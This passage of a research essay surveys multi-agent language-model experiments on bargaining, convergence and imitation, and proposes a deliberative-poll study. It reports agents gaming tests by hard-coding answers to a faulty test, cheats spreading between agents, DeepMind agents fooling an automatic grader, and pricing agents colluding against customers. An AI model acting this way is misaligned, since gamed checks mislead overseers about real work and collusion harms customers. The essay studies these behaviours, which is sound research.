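Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how well each voter's argument reflected its assigned value. By this measure, both sides had argued faithfully in only about half of the expected conflicts between values. Giving faithful voters more weight reduced concentration in the child welfare debates but slightly increased it in the housing debates, where the two most faithful points of view both tended to favour deregulation. Better representation can produce more agreement or less, so the amount of disagreement among a system's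 agents doesn't show how good the system is.

In earlier versions, Sela let the voters reconsider after reading one another's criticisms. The small models either kept their position unchanged or abandoned it completely. When Sela instead asked them to check their own reasoning, none changed a vote in ten test runs. Agents like these might appear to converge through discussion when one side had merely given in. Stronger models can weigh arguments more carefully, but Sela's debates didn't test whether they would hold on to an assigned value.

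### Agreement that comes from shared training

Larger models also make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name, which their instructions hadn't suggested. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission", again without any suggestion in their instructions.

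Suppose the agents bargaining over Ana's library and Ben's swimming pool run on the same model. If that model usually treats an even split as a fair compromise, both agents may propose one in their first message. They would seem to have reached a quick and friendly settlement, but they might have proposed the same split if Ana had cared ten times as much about the library as Ben did about the pool. The models that split two goods almost equally in Albayaydh and Zhao's test may have done something similar.

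Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training that rewards models for being agreeable might also lead agents to concede too early. That could explain why GPT-5.4 Mini accepted so many packages below its minimum. But poor arithmetic could also explain it, since the model made far fewer of these mistakes when it reasoned first.

Similar agents don't always cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if nobody does. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. In a pricing game, by contrast, competing sellers reached a stable agreement at their customers' expense. They began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed their means of communication, they still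 matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Mixing models from different companies should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Companies train on much of the same text and reward many of the same behaviors, so their models may share habits that mixing them would not reveal. Mixing also brings back the problem Liang and Xu found, where the outcome depends partly on which company's model bargains better.

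### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade.

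When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but every OpenAI model Vaid tested showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

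Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better, but only if it came before anyone had marked the earlier cheat as accepted. In that case, 20% of the warned agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came later.

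Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Imitation doesn't explain all of the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Some agents also cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. Agents may have taken a teammate's cheating partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. Vaid's experiments only partly separate these explanations, but they show that seeing what others do can change an agent's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same.

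The agents showed little sign of a lasting tendency to cheat. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so their behaviour had converged temporarily without any apparent change in values.

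The same thing has happened in a more realistic setting. Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Some were reluctant at first but used the trick because they were competing with agents that already did.

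Imitation is harder to measure outside a controlled experiment. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from one another on a message board. It points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may therefore have influenced one another less than their similar behaviour suggests.

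Personal agents might copy deals in much the same way, although nobody in these studies was bargaining. Suppose ten households on a street each agree to let a delivery truck through for £2, and a shared record marks each deal as a success. An eleventh household has a child with asthma and would want £10 if it understood the risk. Its agent might still ask for £2 because the other agents on the street did. The record would then show eleven households in agreement, even though the eleventh household's agent had hardly considered what that household wanted.

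### Comparing a bargain with considered values

None of these simulations compares a negotiated result with what the principals would want after reflection. Several use a benchmark, such as the highest joint score, a theoretical equilibrium or the product of the parties' gains, but the researchers calculated it from interests they had made up and fixed in advance. *Fair Agents* (2026) mentions a related study in which Uchoa and colleagues compared mediation by language models with social choice rules. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, while the rules tended to maximise total utility. The comparison doesn't show which method comes closer to people's considered values.

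A decisive simulation would need real people to supply those values. If a language model invented them, the agents might match the benchmark only because they had the same training as that model. Researchers could recruit 600 people in groups of six and give each group several joint local decisions, such as delivery hours, a noise barrier and the expansion of a poultry farm. They would record each person's factual beliefs, values and strength of feeling, and have an AI agent interview each person. The participants would then spend a weekend in a deliberative poll and answer the same questions again afterwards and six months later.

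Before seeing any results, the researchers would publish the rule for turning the later answers into a benchmark, including how to compare one person's gains with another's. They shouldn't leave this choice to a language model. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models dividing resources strongly favor maximizing the total, often creating severe inequality, and that social persuasion can change their allocations.

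The agents would then bargain many times with different information. Comparing the results would show where a bargain goes wrong:

| What each agent receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Its principal's answers after the weekend | How much bargaining itself departs from the benchmark |
| The first interview, with instructions to predict those answers | How much is lost because agents predict reflection badly |
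| The first interview, with instructions to follow present wishes | How much is lost by ignoring reflection |
| A stranger's first interview | How much of the result depends on the principals at all |

The last row is the most important check on shared training. Outcomes can be scored by what the real principals want after the weekend, with no deal at 0 and the benchmark at 100. If agents with the right interviews score 80 and agents with strangers' interviews score 78, most of the apparent success comes from a generic compromise that the model would have offered anyone. If the scores are 80 and 40, the agents are learning something important from the people they represent. Researchers should also apply a simple voting rule to the first interviews, because bargaining is hardly worth doing if it works no better than a vote.

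Researchers could rerun the simulation with the same principals under different conditions. They could run every agent on one model, then on several, rotating the models so that no point of view is always represented by the same one. They could give one person a much better fallback if talks fail and measure how much this changes the outcome. They could also show the agents earlier groups' deals to test whether imitation makes later groups' deals differ from what those later groups want.

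In some runs, the principals should be able to intervene. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI adviser but earned the most when an agent acted without them. In the simulation, researchers could check whether people who overrule their agents move the deal towards or away from the values they later hold.

The experiment could measure each kind of convergence separately. People's answers before and after the weekend would show whether their values converged, their acceptance of the deal would show whether they compromised, and the deal's distance from the benchmark would show how well it matched their considered values.

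The benchmark might depend on which briefings people received. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of each group to one balanced set of briefings and half to another, then estimating, for each set, what the benchmark would have been if everyone had received it. If the two estimates were close together, a bargain far from both would clearly have missed the group's reflective values. If they were further from each other than the bargain was from either, the experiment couldn't show that the bargain had missed those values, because the values would depend on which briefings people read.
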